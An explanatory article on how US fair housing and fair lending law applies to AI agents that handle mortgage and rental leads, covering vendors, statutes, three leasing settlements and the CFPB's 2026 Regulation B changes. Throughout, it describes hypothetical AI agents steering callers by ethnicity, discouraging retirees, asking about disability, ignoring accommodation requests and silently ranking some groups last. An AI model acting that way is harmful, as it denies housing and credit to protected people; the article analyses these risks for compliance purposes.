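# Fair lending and fair housing liability when AI agents handle mortgage and housing leads

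## AI agents in housing and credit sales, and the laws against discrimination

In the United States, lenders, mortgage brokers and landlords increasingly use AI agents for the first conversation with a person who wants a loan or a home. An AI agent uses a large language model to converse by voice or text, and it can also act, for example by booking a viewing or updating a customer's record. A lead is a person who has shown interest but has not yet applied. Sales staff have always sorted leads, and an agent performs lead triage when it qualifies, ranks, routes or drops them before any human deals with them.

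The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) forbids it in lending. Congress wrote both when people handled the first contact with customers, but neither contains an exception for software. In *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane advises landlords that leasing chatbots create no new duties under fair housing law but change how the risk arises and how fast it can spread.

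### From web form to loan officer

A mortgage lead usually starts with a web form or a phone call. *Two Decades of Band-Aids*, by Conduit, which sells voice agents to lenders, describes a borrower who completes a rate-comparison form at 9:30 in the evening and gets a call from the agent within 30 seconds. When the online lender Better launched its voice agent, Betsy, in 2024, chief executive Vishal Garg said the agent contacts consumers as soon as they submit their details or a marketing partner such as LendingTree passes them on, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Better.com Unveils Betsy, The First Voice-Based AI Loan Assistant*. The agent decides little at this point because the lender has already chosen which leads to buy and how quickly to call them.

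A speech recognizer turns the caller's audio into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesizer reads the reply aloud. Rothwell describes this design for Betsy in *Better leverages ElevenAgents to build Betsy and make AI assisted loans accessible*, a case study from ElevenLabs, which supplies the voice technology. Better started with a single speech-to-speech model and switched because the three-part version gave it lower delay, more control and better reliability. The language model receives only the transcript, not the caller's voice, so if the recognizer gets an income figure wrong, the model works from the wrong figure.

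The agent then asks qualifying questions. CallSphere's *How AI Qualifies and Routes Mortgage Leads Fast*, another vendor's account, lists purchase or refinance, approximate loan amount, property type, rough credit standing, timeline, and whether the caller already has a realtor or another lender. Conduit adds down payment and employment status, and notes that a self-employed borrower gets different follow-up questions from a salaried one. The language model has the most freedom at this stage. The lender supplies the list, but the model decides the wording, the order, the follow-ups, and how to interpret a vague answer.

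Products differ in which system scores the lead. CallSphere's agent scores it against the lender's rules and chooses the next step during the call. At Better, a separate loan engine, Tinman, computes pricing and eligibility, and Betsy only communicates the result. Better's arrangement is safer because a fixed engine gives the same answer to the same inputs. But those inputs can come from the call, so a misheard answer or a question the agent never asked can change the result even when the calculation is correct.

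The score determines how the agent routes each lead. A caller with a purchase contract goes straight to a human loan officer, along with a summary of the conversation. Outside office hours, Conduit's agent books a callback for the next morning and makes the call itself. Leads that do not convert on the first call get follow-up contacts, which may continue for weeks without human involvement. The agent's decisions, or the rules it applies, can therefore decide whether a person ever talks to someone with the authority to help. For rentals, the sequence is shorter and ends in a booked tour instead of a conversation with a loan officer, but the agent plays the same role.

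Lenders already use these systems at scale. According to ElevenLabs, Betsy placed or took 1.89 million calls in 2025 and handles 35.5% of borrower inquiries from start to finish, which saves Better's loan officers more than 1,666 hours a month. That is about 38 seconds saved per call, which suggests that many of the calls were very short or reached nobody. UWM, a wholesale lender that works through independent mortgage brokers, offers those brokers an agent named Mia that calls recently prequalified borrowers and can speak Spanish.

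EliseAI is the best-documented supplier of AI agents to landlords. Its review of the year, *2025 Wrapped* (Walsh, 2025), reports that its agent was the first point of contact for 778,766 people who moved home in 2025. The company claims a presence in one of every six US apartment units, according to RENX's *Less than half of multifamily operators have integrated AI into operations*. Its agent is also available in rental listings on Zillow, where EliseAI found that renters who used it between October 2025 and April 2026 were 43% more likely to apply than renters who did not. This is weak evidence that the agent leads to more applications, because keener renters are also more likely to ask questions. It does show that many of the renters who apply have talked to the agent.

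### The two statutes

The U.S. Code's *§ 3604. Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing* contains the Fair Housing Act's rules for sellers and landlords. They forbid refusing to sell, rent or negotiate because of a protected characteristic, and offering different terms or services on that basis. They also forbid any statement that indicates a preference or limitation based on one, and falsely claiming that a home is unavailable. Section 3605 covers loans to buy, build, improve, repair or maintain a home, any loan secured by residential property, and the brokering and appraising of homes. The Act applies to landlords, real estate companies, banks and homeowners insurers, according to the Department of Justice's *The Fair Housing Act*.

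The U.S. Code partly exempts some small owners, in provisions alongside *§ 3602. Definitions*. One exemption covers owners who live in a building of up to four units. The other covers some private owners of up to three single-family houses who sell or rent without a broker or anyone else in the real estate business. Neither exemption lifts the ban on discriminatory statements, so what an exempt landlord's chatbot tells a caller can still violate the Fair Housing Act.

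A person who suspects housing discrimination can complain to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) or sue in federal or state court. The limit for a HUD complaint is one year, according to the Department of Justice. The Department of Justice sues over repeated or systematic discrimination, and over violations against a group that raise an issue of public importance. It also takes cases that HUD refers.

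ECOA covers all credit, including business loans and mortgages. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, creditors may not discriminate against an applicant in "any aspect of a credit transaction". The Federal Reserve first wrote the detailed rules, Regulation B, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has administered them since 2011. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, the regulation's general ban on discrimination and its ban on discouraging people from applying also cover real estate brokers, home builders and others who only take applications and refer people to lenders, or who choose lenders for them.

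Enforcement of ECOA is spread more widely. The CFPB's *§ 1002.16 Enforcement, penalties and liabilities* assigns it to the CFPB, the federal bank regulators and several other agencies. The Federal Trade Commission covers creditors not assigned to another agency. The CFPB and the bank regulators must refer a creditor to the Attorney General when they have reason to believe it has a pattern of unlawfully discouraging or denying applications. Applicants can also sue within five years and recover their actual losses plus punitive damages of up to $10,000 each. In a class action, punitive damages are capped at $500,000 or 1% of the creditor's net worth, whichever is less.

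The Fair Housing Act and ECOA both cover mortgage leads, and the Justice Department may sue a mortgage lender under both at once. A renter's inquiry normally involves only the Fair Housing Act. This matters because the two laws' lists of protected characteristics differ. The Fair Housing Act originally covered race, color, religion and national origin; Congress added sex in 1974, and disability and familial status in 1988. ECOA covered only sex and marital status when it was enacted in 1974, and Congress added the rest of its list in 1976.

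| Characteristic | Fair Housing Act | ECOA |
|---|---|---|
| Race, color, religion, national origin, sex | Yes | Yes |
| Disability (the statute's word is "handicap") | Yes | **No** |
| Familial status (children under 18 in the home) | Yes | **No** |
| Marital status | **No** | Yes |
| Age, for anyone old enough to make a contract | **No** | Yes |
| Income from public assistance | **No** | Yes |
| Past use of rights under federal consumer credit law | **No** | Yes |
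| Housing voucher or other source of income | **No**, but some state laws protect it | Only where it counts as public assistance |

Some of these terms cover more than their names suggest. Familial status includes pregnancy and people in the process of gaining custody of a child. Regulation B also bars lenders from discriminating against an applicant because of the protected characteristics of the applicant's associates or the race of the property's neighbors. Public assistance includes rent and mortgage supplements, Social Security and unemployment compensation.

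Landlords can overlook the last row of the table. A housing voucher is a government subsidy that pays part of a tenant's rent. Voucher use is not on the federal list of protected characteristics in housing, but a leasing agent that ends the conversation whenever a caller mentions a voucher breaks the law in a state that protects source of income. An agent that works across state lines needs to identify which state's law applies.

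### Four ways a lead can suffer discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, either openly or through a proxy chosen for that purpose. A proxy is a neutral-looking feature, such as a name or ZIP code, that stands in for the characteristic. A leasing agent commits disparate treatment based on familial status if it offers most callers a same-day viewing but tells callers who mention children that someone will get back to them. For credit, the CFPB's *§ 1002.4 General rules* gives examples similar to a loan agent's work, such as demanding more documents from a minority applicant than from a similar nonminority one, or giving men fuller information than women. Such treatment is illegal "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate", so a lender cannot defend itself by arguing that its software has no intentions.

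Steering means directing people toward or away from homes, neighborhoods or loan products because of a protected characteristic. For example, two renters give an agent the same budget and ask for two bedrooms. The agent reads the whole list to one renter but mentions only buildings in a mostly Hispanic district to the other, who has a Spanish surname. Both get polite and accurate answers. The lending equivalent is an agent that describes only subprime loans to minority callers and the full range to everyone else.

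Disparate impact is unjustified, disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, and it requires no difference in treatment. For example, a lender might tell its agent to arrange a human callback only for leads who want to borrow more than $250,000. In a city where Black buyers mostly look at cheaper houses, that rule would deny callbacks to a much larger share of Black leads than white leads, even though the agent applies it identically to every caller. Whether the rule is unlawful depends on the lender's justification and the statute. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but the CFPB removed them from Regulation B in its April 2026 final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*.

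Under Regulation B, a creditor may not discourage applicants or prospective applicants (people who might apply but have not) by making a statement that it knows or should know would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal, or worse terms, because of a protected characteristic. The CFPB gives the example of telling an applicant who mentions being retired that there is no point in applying, which an AI phone agent could also do. The regulation also bans interview scripts that discourage applications in this way, and the written instructions a lender gives its AI agent closely resemble a script.

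### Why the first contact matters

ECOA entitles applicants to the specific reasons a lender turned them down. A lead who gives up after a discouraging call is not entitled to reasons, because the right depends on having applied.

Whether an inquiry becomes an application depends on how the lender responds, not on what the caller says. If the lender evaluates the caller's information, decides to decline and tells her so, the CFPB treats the inquiry as an application, and the lender must send the notice. If she gives her income and down payment and hears only the lender's general policy on loan size, her call is still an inquiry. An AI agent that tells a caller she does not qualify may therefore create a legal record, but it can recite policy and rank her last without creating one.

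Public mortgage data has the same gap. The CFPB's *§ 1003.4 Compilation of reportable data* requires lenders to report the applications they receive and the loans they make or buy, but not their leads. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black leads, equally creditworthy, contact a lender, and its agent passes 500 of the white leads and 250 of the Black leads to loan officers. All of those apply, and the officers approve 80% of each group. The reported denial rate is 20% for both groups, even though the lender has made 400 loans to white borrowers and 200 to Black borrowers. The harm shows up, if anywhere, in the low number of Black applicants, which a lender can attribute to its location or advertising.

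The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 did not mention discouraging people from applying for credit. The Federal Reserve banned it in 1975 to protect people against "discriminatory acts occurring before an application is initiated". The Justice Department warns that renters who are given false information about vacancies or steered elsewhere may never learn that they were discriminated against.

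AI agents can make discrimination both harder and easier to detect. Spencer Fane points out that a landlord who hands first conversations to a vendor's system often loses sight of them, whereas a manager could once overhear and correct a leasing clerk. But a chatbot conversation leaves a transcript, and anyone can repeat the conversation with one detail changed, as often as they like, and compare the answers word for word.

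## Which law reaches each act of the agent, and who answers for it

A company that deploys an AI agent should first list everything the agent does and match each act to a legal provision. The list should include acts that callers never notice, such as ranking a lead, because the Fair Housing Act covers conduct as well as speech.

### The agent's acts, one by one

In the U.S. Code's *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices*, section 3604 covers selling and renting homes, and section 3605 covers home loans and brokering. HUD's regulation *Discriminatory Conduct Under the Fair Housing Act* (1989), amended several times since, gives examples of violations of both sections, in provisions whose numbers begin with 100. The credit rules are in Regulation B, where the numbers begin with 1002.

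| What the agent does | Selling or renting a home | Lending on a home |
|---|---|---|
| Greets the caller | No statement that indicates a preference or limitation: § 3604(c), 100.75 | No discouraging statement: 1002.4(b) |
| Asks qualifying questions | No questions about disability: 100.202(c). No different criteria or procedures: 100.60(b)(4) | No questions about race, religion or national origin, and limits on other subjects: 1002.5 |
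| Recommends homes or loans | No steering: 100.70. No holding back of suitably priced homes: 100.80(b)(4) | No different information about loans: 100.120(b)(1), 1002.4(a) |
| Quotes terms | No different rents or deposits: § 3604(b), 100.60(b)(3), 100.65 | No different rates, costs or loan amounts: § 3605, 100.130(b)(2), 1002.4(a) |
| Refuses | No refusal to rent or negotiate: § 3604(a), 100.60. No false claim that a home is taken: § 3604(d), 100.80 | No discriminatory refusal: § 3605, 1002.4(a). Notice of a denial: 1002.9 |
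| Ranks leads | No codes or other devices to segregate or reject people: 100.70(d)(2) | No discrimination in making loans available: § 3605, 100.120. Also 1002.4(a), once the person has applied |
| Ends a call | No refusal to negotiate: § 3604(a). No discouraging a person from viewing a home: 100.70(c)(1) | No withholding of loan information: 100.120(b)(1). Notice if an application is incomplete: 1002.9(c) |
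| Does not call back | No conduct that makes a home unavailable: § 3604(a), 100.70(b) | No withholding of loan information: 100.120(b)(1). Reasonable diligence in completing an application: 1002.2(f) |

Disability is missing from section 3604(a) and (b), but subsection (f) contains equivalent bans for it.

Most of these provisions concern unequal treatment, but the rules on statements and questions are stricter because an agent can break them while treating everyone alike. If a leasing agent tells every caller that a building is ideal for couples without children, it breaks the statements rule on every call. A test that compares how the agent treats two callers would miss the violation.

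The statements rule also covers statements made outside the agent's conversations. HUD's examples include expressing a discriminatory preference to employees, brokers or "any other persons", so a landlord who writes "we prefer young professionals, no kids" on a vendor's setup form may have broken the rule before the agent takes its first call.

A recommendation can be steering even when it is meant to help. Under HUD's definition, an agent steers people if, because of a protected characteristic, it assigns them to a particular floor or part of a community, exaggerates a home's drawbacks, or leaves out its attractions. An agent that offers families with children only ground-floor apartments near the playground is steering them, even if many parents would have chosen those apartments anyway. False statements about availability also count as violations, even when the caller is a tester with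 no interest in renting.

### Questions the agent may not ask

HUD forbids a landlord's agent to ask whether an applicant, a future resident or anyone associated with them has a disability, or how severe it is. The agent may ask whether applicants can meet the requirements of the tenancy, if it asks all of them. It may also ask whether someone qualifies for a home reserved for disabled people. A conversational model can break this rule with a friendly follow-up question, such as asking a caller who wants to live nearer to a hospital what they are being treated for.

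For mortgages, the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* sets limits that often depend on exact wording, which is a problem for a model that generates its own phrasing.

| Subject | A mortgage agent may ask | It may not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status | "Are you married, unmarried or separated?" | "Are you single or divorced?" |
| Spouse | About a spouse who will share the loan, or whose income the caller is relying on | "What does your husband do?" when neither is true |
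| Children | The number and ages of dependents, if it asks regardless of sex or marital status | Whether the caller plans to have children |
| Income | "What is your salary?" | Whether income is alimony or child support, unless it first explains that the caller need not reveal this |
| Origin | Immigration status | "Where is your family from?" |

Lenders have more freedom to ask about spouses in community property states, where the law treats much of a couple's property as shared. If a caller volunteers information the agent may not ask for, the agent does not break the rules by hearing it. But the law limits how lenders use the answers even to questions they may ask. For example, a lender may ask about dependents, but ranking a lead lower for having children is illegal because the Fair Housing Act covers familial status in lending.

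### A gap for leads who hear nothing

ECOA may not cover an agent's silent ranking of mortgage leads. The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* explains that the regulation generally protects only people who have requested or received credit. The ban on discouragement extends to prospective applicants, but it covers only oral or written statements. If a lead asks for general information and the agent then ranks her last because of a protected characteristic, she has received no discouraging statement and may not count as an applicant.

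The Fair Housing Act fills most of this gap. Section 3605 protects "any person", and HUD's examples of violations include failing to provide information about available loans. But the Act does not cover age, marital status or income from public assistance. A lender whose agent never calls back older people might therefore avoid liability under both federal laws, unless a court treated the original inquiry as a request for credit. State law may still apply.

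### When an inquiry becomes an application

A lender that evaluates a caller's details and turns her down has denied an application, even if it calls the conversation a chat or a prequalification. The CFPB looks at a lender's actual practice, so a lender whose agent makes credit decisions by phone counts as accepting phone applications, even if its written policy requires a form.

In a hypothetical call, Dana asks a lender about buying a $300,000 house. The agent quotes current rates and explains that the lender wants a borrower's monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, to stay below 45% of income. This is an inquiry because the agent has only described the lender's terms.

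The agent then asks about Dana's finances. She has $15,000 for a down payment, earns $6,000 a month and pays $1,500 a month on a car and student loans. Her call is still an inquiry because collecting information does not create an application.

Next, the agent calculates that the mortgage would cost about $1,900 a month. Dana's monthly debt payments would then total $3,400, or 57% of her $6,000 income. It tells her, "With your current debts, we wouldn't be able to approve this loan." The lender has now denied an application, although Dana never asked to apply and probably thinks she only made a phone call. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* gives a very similar example, in which a lender tells a consumer that it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy.

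The call would have remained an inquiry if the agent had repeated the 45% limit, explained that a loan officer would need to see all of Dana's qualifications, and offered to send an application form. The CFPB also lets a lender evaluate a caller's details and tell her what loan amount and rate she could qualify for without turning the call into an application. On these figures, the agent might have told Dana that she could borrow about $180,000. It is less clear that the call would then have remained an inquiry, because she had named a house that would need a $285,000 loan and could reasonably hear the answer as a refusal, so a cautious lender would treat it as one.

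After a denial by phone, the agent must ask for Dana's name and address so that the lender can send written notice. If she declines to give them, the lender has no further duty to notify her. Otherwise the lender generally has 30 days to send the notice, which must give the specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. The reasons must match the factors the lender actually considered. If a fixed rule caused the denial, such as automatic rejection after a bankruptcy, the lender must name the factor that triggered the rule. It cannot call the application incomplete if it had enough information to decide.

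This is straightforward when a separate loan engine calculated the ratio, because the lender can look up the calculation. It is much harder when the language model itself decided, from the whole conversation, that a caller was a poor prospect. The model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards, but the lender may have no reliable record of which facts led to the decision. A more common failure is that the agent marks Dana "not qualified" in the customer database and nobody sends a letter.

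Some lenders may respond by forbidding their agents to refuse anyone. This avoids the notice duty, but Dana never learns that paying off her car would help. It also makes silent ranking more likely, because the lender can still choose not to call people its agent cannot refuse. A better design lets the agent pass on the loan engine's refusals and sends the required notice every time.

Once a person has applied, the lender must work with reasonable diligence to complete the application, for example by promptly contacting the applicant for a missing address. If the lender asks by phone for missing information and the applicant does not supply it, the lender must send a written notice. An agent that does not follow up on a dropped call may therefore breach Regulation B if the caller was an applicant, but not if she was only a lead. A lender generally may not ask about race during an inquiry,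 but it must request this information for monitoring when it takes an application for many types of home loan, so an agent that handles both stages needs to track which one it is in.

The Fair Housing Act gives renters no equivalent right to notice, but it also sets no such threshold. Its ban on refusing to negotiate protects a person who has only called about a rental.

### Who is liable

The law holds people and companies liable, not software. HUD's rules require a "broker or agent" to be a person, and their list of "persons" includes individuals, corporations and partnerships. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense, and the companies behind it are responsible for its conduct.

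A landlord is liable for its own conduct, which arguably includes what its software tells callers. It is also liable for discrimination by its employees and legal agents, whether or not it knew. HUD defines an agent as anyone authorized to act for another person in any matter related to selling or renting, which seems to include a vendor that answers inquiries and books viewings for a landlord. Even if the vendor is only a third party, the landlord must act promptly to stop discrimination that it knew or should have known about and had the power to correct. A landlord with a transcript of every conversation will struggle to argue that it could not have known.

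The exemption for some owners of single-family houses applies only if they rent without a broker or anyone else in the real estate business. Because HUD defines a broker or agent broadly, an owner who signs up for a vendor's AI leasing agent may lose the exemption.

The vendor may also be liable for its own conduct. Section 3604 forbids certain acts no matter who commits them, so a company whose chatbot tells renters that a building does not accept them is exposed to liability even if it owns no buildings. Section 3605 applies only to businesses that engage in residential real estate transactions, such as making loans or brokering homes, so a software company that supplies a lender may fall outside it. A vendor of leasing agents therefore seems more exposed under the Fair Housing Act than a vendor of mortgage agents.

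For credit, liability depends on who counts as a "creditor". Under Regulation B, the term covers everyone who participates in the credit decision, which could include a vendor whose system decides which callers to decline. It also covers some lead sellers. The Federal Reserve's parallel version of Regulation B includes anyone who regularly refers applicants or prospective applicants to lenders in the ordinary course of business, or who selects lenders for them. A comparison website that matches each borrower with three lenders seems to qualify. A company that only sells lists of phone numbers is a harder case, because it may not be referring anyone. Referrers must obey the bans on discrimination and discouragement, but the rules on denial notices do not apply to them in that role.

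If a lead seller's chatbot screens out callers with Spanish surnames and the seller sells the remaining leads to a lender, Regulation B makes the lender liable for the seller's violation only if the lender knew of the practice, or had reasonable notice of it, before becoming involved in the transaction. The Fair Housing Act may go further, since a company can be liable for discrimination it should have known about and had the power to correct. A lender that writes the seller's screening questions has more of that power than one that buys leads at auction. A lender that keeps buying after a complaint has revealed the problem risks liability under both laws.

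### The leasing cases

In three cases, fair housing groups have applied these rules to leasing technology and call centers. All three concerned housing vouchers and ended in settlements without an admission of wrongdoing. No court ruled on whether the companies had discriminated.

**Harbor Group and PERQ.** Elizabeth Richardson, a Black renter with a housing voucher, inquired about Northgate Crossing Apartments in Wheeling, Illinois. Harbor Group Management ran the property, and PERQ supplied the automated leasing assistant on its website. The assistant told her the property would not accept her voucher, according to Open Communities (2024), a fair housing nonprofit near Chicago. She complained to Open Communities, which investigated the assistant's statements at more than 100 Harbor properties and sued in federal court in September 2023.

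The Fair Housing Act does not protect voucher holders as such, so the suit relied on race. Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) reported that Black people make up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area. The group argued that a blanket ban on vouchers therefore had a discriminatory impact on Black renters. The complaint also alleged that the companies "intentionally employed" PERQ's system to communicate the ban, as quoted in The Daily Northwestern's *Open Communities lawsuit alleges racial income based housing discrimination* (2023).

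The parties settled in January 2024 through a consent decree, which a court can enforce. Harbor agreed not to deny housing to voucher applicants based solely on their source of income, and accepted two years of monitoring by Open Communities. According to the local news site Evanston Now, Harbor also had to report its voucher applications and denials in Illinois and seven other states. PERQ agreed not to supply any client with a leasing assistant that violates the Fair Housing Act by automatically denying voucher holders. Open Communities would help both companies write the assistant's answers about vouchers. The payment is confidential.

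PERQ's promise matters most to other vendors because it covers all of PERQ's clients. But it binds only PERQ, and it leaves open whether a court would have accepted the argument about race.

Entrata sells property management software and runs a call center for landlords. Its clients filled in questionnaires about their policies, and call center staff used them to answer renters. The arrangement was very similar to using an AI agent, except that people followed the instructions. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, D.C., tested the city's Adams View Apartments in December 2020 and February 2021. It sued in April 2022, alleging that the building refused voucher holders and so discriminated by source of income and race. The suit relied on the District's human rights and consumer protection laws, not the Fair Housing Act. The District's attorney general joined the case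 that December, according to *DC AG, Civil Rights Group Settle Voucher Bias Claims* (Monterose, 2023).

The judge refused Entrata's request to dismiss the claims against it and held that the group had the right to sue under both laws, the Equal Rights Center (2023) reported. The ruling let the case proceed but did not decide whether Entrata had broken the law.

The D.C. Superior Court's *Consent Order* (2023) ended the suit on December 6, 2023. The defendants agreed to pay $235,000, including a $15,000 penalty to the District. Entrata had to hard-code its information sheets so that staff would answer "Yes" when a renter asked about vouchers. This applied to every client property nationwide in a place that bans source-of-income discrimination, and clients could no longer choose another answer. The order also provided for 20 compliance tests over three years, ten of them on properties that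 use Entrata's call center. It expires on December 6, 2026.

Hard-coding answers is a good approach for AI agents. The instructions a landlord gives a chatbot do much the same job as a landlord's questionnaire, and if the system supplies a fixed answer about vouchers, neither the landlord nor the language model can change it.

**Tenant Turner**, the third company, makes software that lets renters book their own viewings. In May 2024 the National Fair Housing Alliance and two Pennsylvania groups filed a federal administrative complaint after testing the platform and reviewing its listings. They alleged that the platform let landlords use screening criteria to restrict voucher holders from booking viewings themselves. Tenant Turner replied that these renters could still contact the landlord directly.

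The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement* (2026) announced the settlement on July 1. Tenant Turner had already removed the features that could filter out voucher holders. It agreed to adopt an equal opportunity policy, train its staff, require new advertisers to certify that they follow fair housing law, and pay the fair housing organizations $85,000.

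Tenant Turner's case is the closest of the three to lead triage. The alleged harm came from sending some renters through a slower process and did not require the software to refuse anyone. An AI agent that books viewings for most callers but tells the others to phone the office would create the same problem.

In all three cases, the alleged discrimination came from a policy that a landlord could choose and that software or a script then applied. The cases give little guidance on a harder situation, in which the landlord's instructions are lawful but the language model still treats callers differently.

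### Requests for disability accommodation

A landlord must make reasonable changes to its rules, policies, practices or services when a disabled person may need them to have an equal opportunity to use and enjoy a home. HUD's examples are allowing a blind tenant's guide dog in a building with a no-pets policy, and reserving a parking space near the door for a tenant who cannot walk far. Landlords must also let disabled tenants make reasonable modifications at their own expense, and may not charge them a larger security deposit for doing so.

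An AI agent can fail here by not recognizing a request. Suppose a caller mentions that her dog warns her before seizures, and the agent replies with the building's no-pets rule. The reply accurately reflects the agent's instructions, but it also refuses a request that closely resembles HUD's guide dog example. The agent cannot solve this by asking about her condition, because HUD bans questions about disability. It needs to recognize the request from what she has volunteered and pass it to a person with the authority to decide.

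Delay is harder to judge. Jinbo Chen, founder of the property technology company Valis Residential, imagines a Saturday when a leasing office is closed. A chatbot immediately answers one renter's question about a balcony and sends an application link. Ten minutes later another renter asks whether the same apartment is wheelchair accessible, and the chatbot replies that a leasing agent will respond on Monday. By then the first renter has taken the apartment. Chen calls this disparate impact. It could also be discrimination in services, or a failure to accommodate if the second renter had asked for a change in the usual process. HUD's accommodation rule sets no deadline for a reply, so a court would have to look at the facts, but a reply that arrives after the apartment is taken leaves the renter no better off than a refusal.

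Chen recommends that a renter who raises a sensitive subject should get the same application link and viewing times as anyone else, in the same conversation. This is sound advice and requires little of the landlord. The agent should also answer factual questions, such as the width of a doorway, from the property's records. It should not grant or refuse accommodations itself, because whether one is reasonable depends on circumstances that rarely become clear in a short call.

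HUD's definition of disability includes speech and hearing impairments. If the speech recognizer cannot understand a caller with such an impairment, and the caller asks for a human or a text conversation, an AI leasing agent that insists on continuing by voice may be refusing an accommodation. Mortgage calls differ because the accommodation duty is in section 3604, and section 3605, which covers mortgage lending, has no equivalent clause. Lenders still may not discriminate because of disability, and other disability laws may cover their phone service.

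## What the CFPB, HUD and the states now enforce

Congress has not recently amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or the Fair Housing Act, but federal agencies now interpret both more narrowly than they did in 2024. The CFPB has rewritten parts of Regulation B, and HUD has withdrawn guidance and proposed to delete its disparate-impact rule. Some states have said they will keep enforcing the protections that federal agencies are dropping.

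### Regulation B without disparate impact

The CFPB published its final rule on April 22, 2026, and the rule took effect on July 21. The Bureau adopted its November 2025 proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of which opposed it.

Since 1977, Regulation B had stated that Congress meant an "effects test", its term for disparate impact, to apply to lending decisions. It now states that ECOA does not provide for the test. A lender can still break the law by using a neutral criterion, but only if the criterion works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of that characteristic.

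If a lender reserves human callbacks for people who want to borrow more than $250,000 in order to save its loan officers' time, the CFPB no longer regards the rule as a violation of ECOA, however many Black leads it excludes. If a manager chose that figure because it would exclude Black neighborhoods, the rule is disparate treatment. The agent behaves identically in both cases, so the evidence of intent would have to come from the lender's emails, meeting notes and instructions to its vendor. Either way, a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act remains possible.

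The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA lacks language the Supreme Court relied on when it accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Court based its decision partly on that law's references to the consequences of actions as well as the motives behind them. The CFPB also argues that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to consider race in order to even out their results, which may be unconstitutional, and that its burden on AI developers could hold back models that would expand credit.

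The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), which brought the complaint against Tenant Turner, sued to overturn the rule in May. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) points out that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics. The Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact. A 1976 Senate report named *Griggs* as a guide to applying ECOA, and in 1995 and 1997 Congress declined to pass bills that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. The CFPB replies that a committee report cannot add what the statute leaves out, and that Congress's failure to change a law is weak evidence of what the law means.

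Appeals courts have not settled whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. Two assumed that it does without deciding the point. Two others accepted such claims with little analysis, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. The CFPB's argument that ECOA excludes these claims is stronger than its opponents' on the text but weaker on the history. The Supreme Court has recently put text first, which favors the Bureau. But courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, and a judge could still allow an ECOA claim that the CFPB would not bring.

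The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which lenders design for people who would otherwise not get credit. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. An agent that still screens callers for an older program with these criteria needs new instructions.

The CFPB's earlier papers on AI described duties that already existed, so they matter less than they may appear to. In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the Bureau explained that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons for a denial, and in a 2023 report it warned about chatbots that give customers wrong answers. The 2026 rule does not amend the section of Regulation B on denial notices. Lenders should cite the regulation in their policies instead of the papers, because the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025 and can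 withdraw others as easily.

### What still counts as discouragement

The CFPB kept the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit but changed each of its main elements.

| Element | Before July 21, 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Statements. The official commentary also referred to "acts or practices" | Only spoken or written words and visual images |
| Audience | Applicants and prospective applicants, which regulators took to include people left out of a lender's marketing | Only people at whom the lender directed the statement |
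| Effect | Would discourage a reasonable person from applying, on a prohibited basis | Would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic |
| Lender's knowledge | No requirement in the text | The lender knows or should know of that effect |

The examples of the retired applicant and the discouraging interview script remain. A lender also may not direct statements at the general public that express a discriminatory preference or a policy of exclusion. The older version of this example covered advertising that would "express, imply, or suggest" such a preference, while the new version keeps only "express".

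The CFPB also lists statements that lenders may make. Lenders may encourage one group to apply, voice support for local police, and suggest that people seek out financial literacy resources. They may also advise buyers to look into a neighborhood's schools, grocery stores and crime statistics.

The Bureau says that regulators had stretched the old ban to cover ordinary business decisions, such as where to open a branch or advertise, and that lenders had become afraid to speak freely. State attorneys general and consumer groups replied that the Bureau had offered no evidence of this. They also warned that lenders could now deter people without making an openly discouraging statement. The Bureau concedes that some people may not apply for credit as a result, and that some lenders may engage less with certain groups.

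Suppose a home builder uses an AI agent to sell new houses and refer buyers to lenders. The Fair Housing Act's ban on discriminatory statements applies to what the agent says to sell houses, and Regulation B's ban on discouragement applies to the builder because it makes referrals. The classifications of particular sentences below are interpretations of the legal texts, since no court has yet applied the new wording to an AI agent.

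| What the agent says or does | Old Regulation B | New Regulation B | Fair Housing Act's ban on statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Since you're retired, I wouldn't bother applying for a loan." | Violation | Violation | No violation, because the Act does not cover age |
| "With three kids, you'd be happier in another development." | No violation, because ECOA does not cover familial status | No violation, for the same reason | Violation |
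| To a Black caller: "Almost everyone there is white. Would you be comfortable?" | Probable violation | Probably no violation, because it concerns neighbors and not credit | Probable violation |
| "Check the crime figures before you buy in that area." | Depends on context | Permitted | Depends on context |
| "Could someone who speaks proper English call us instead?" | Probable violation | Unclear | Probable violation |
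| Promises every caller a callback, but never calls people with Arabic names | Arguable, as a "practice" | No violation | No violation of this ban, but other parts of the Act forbid it |

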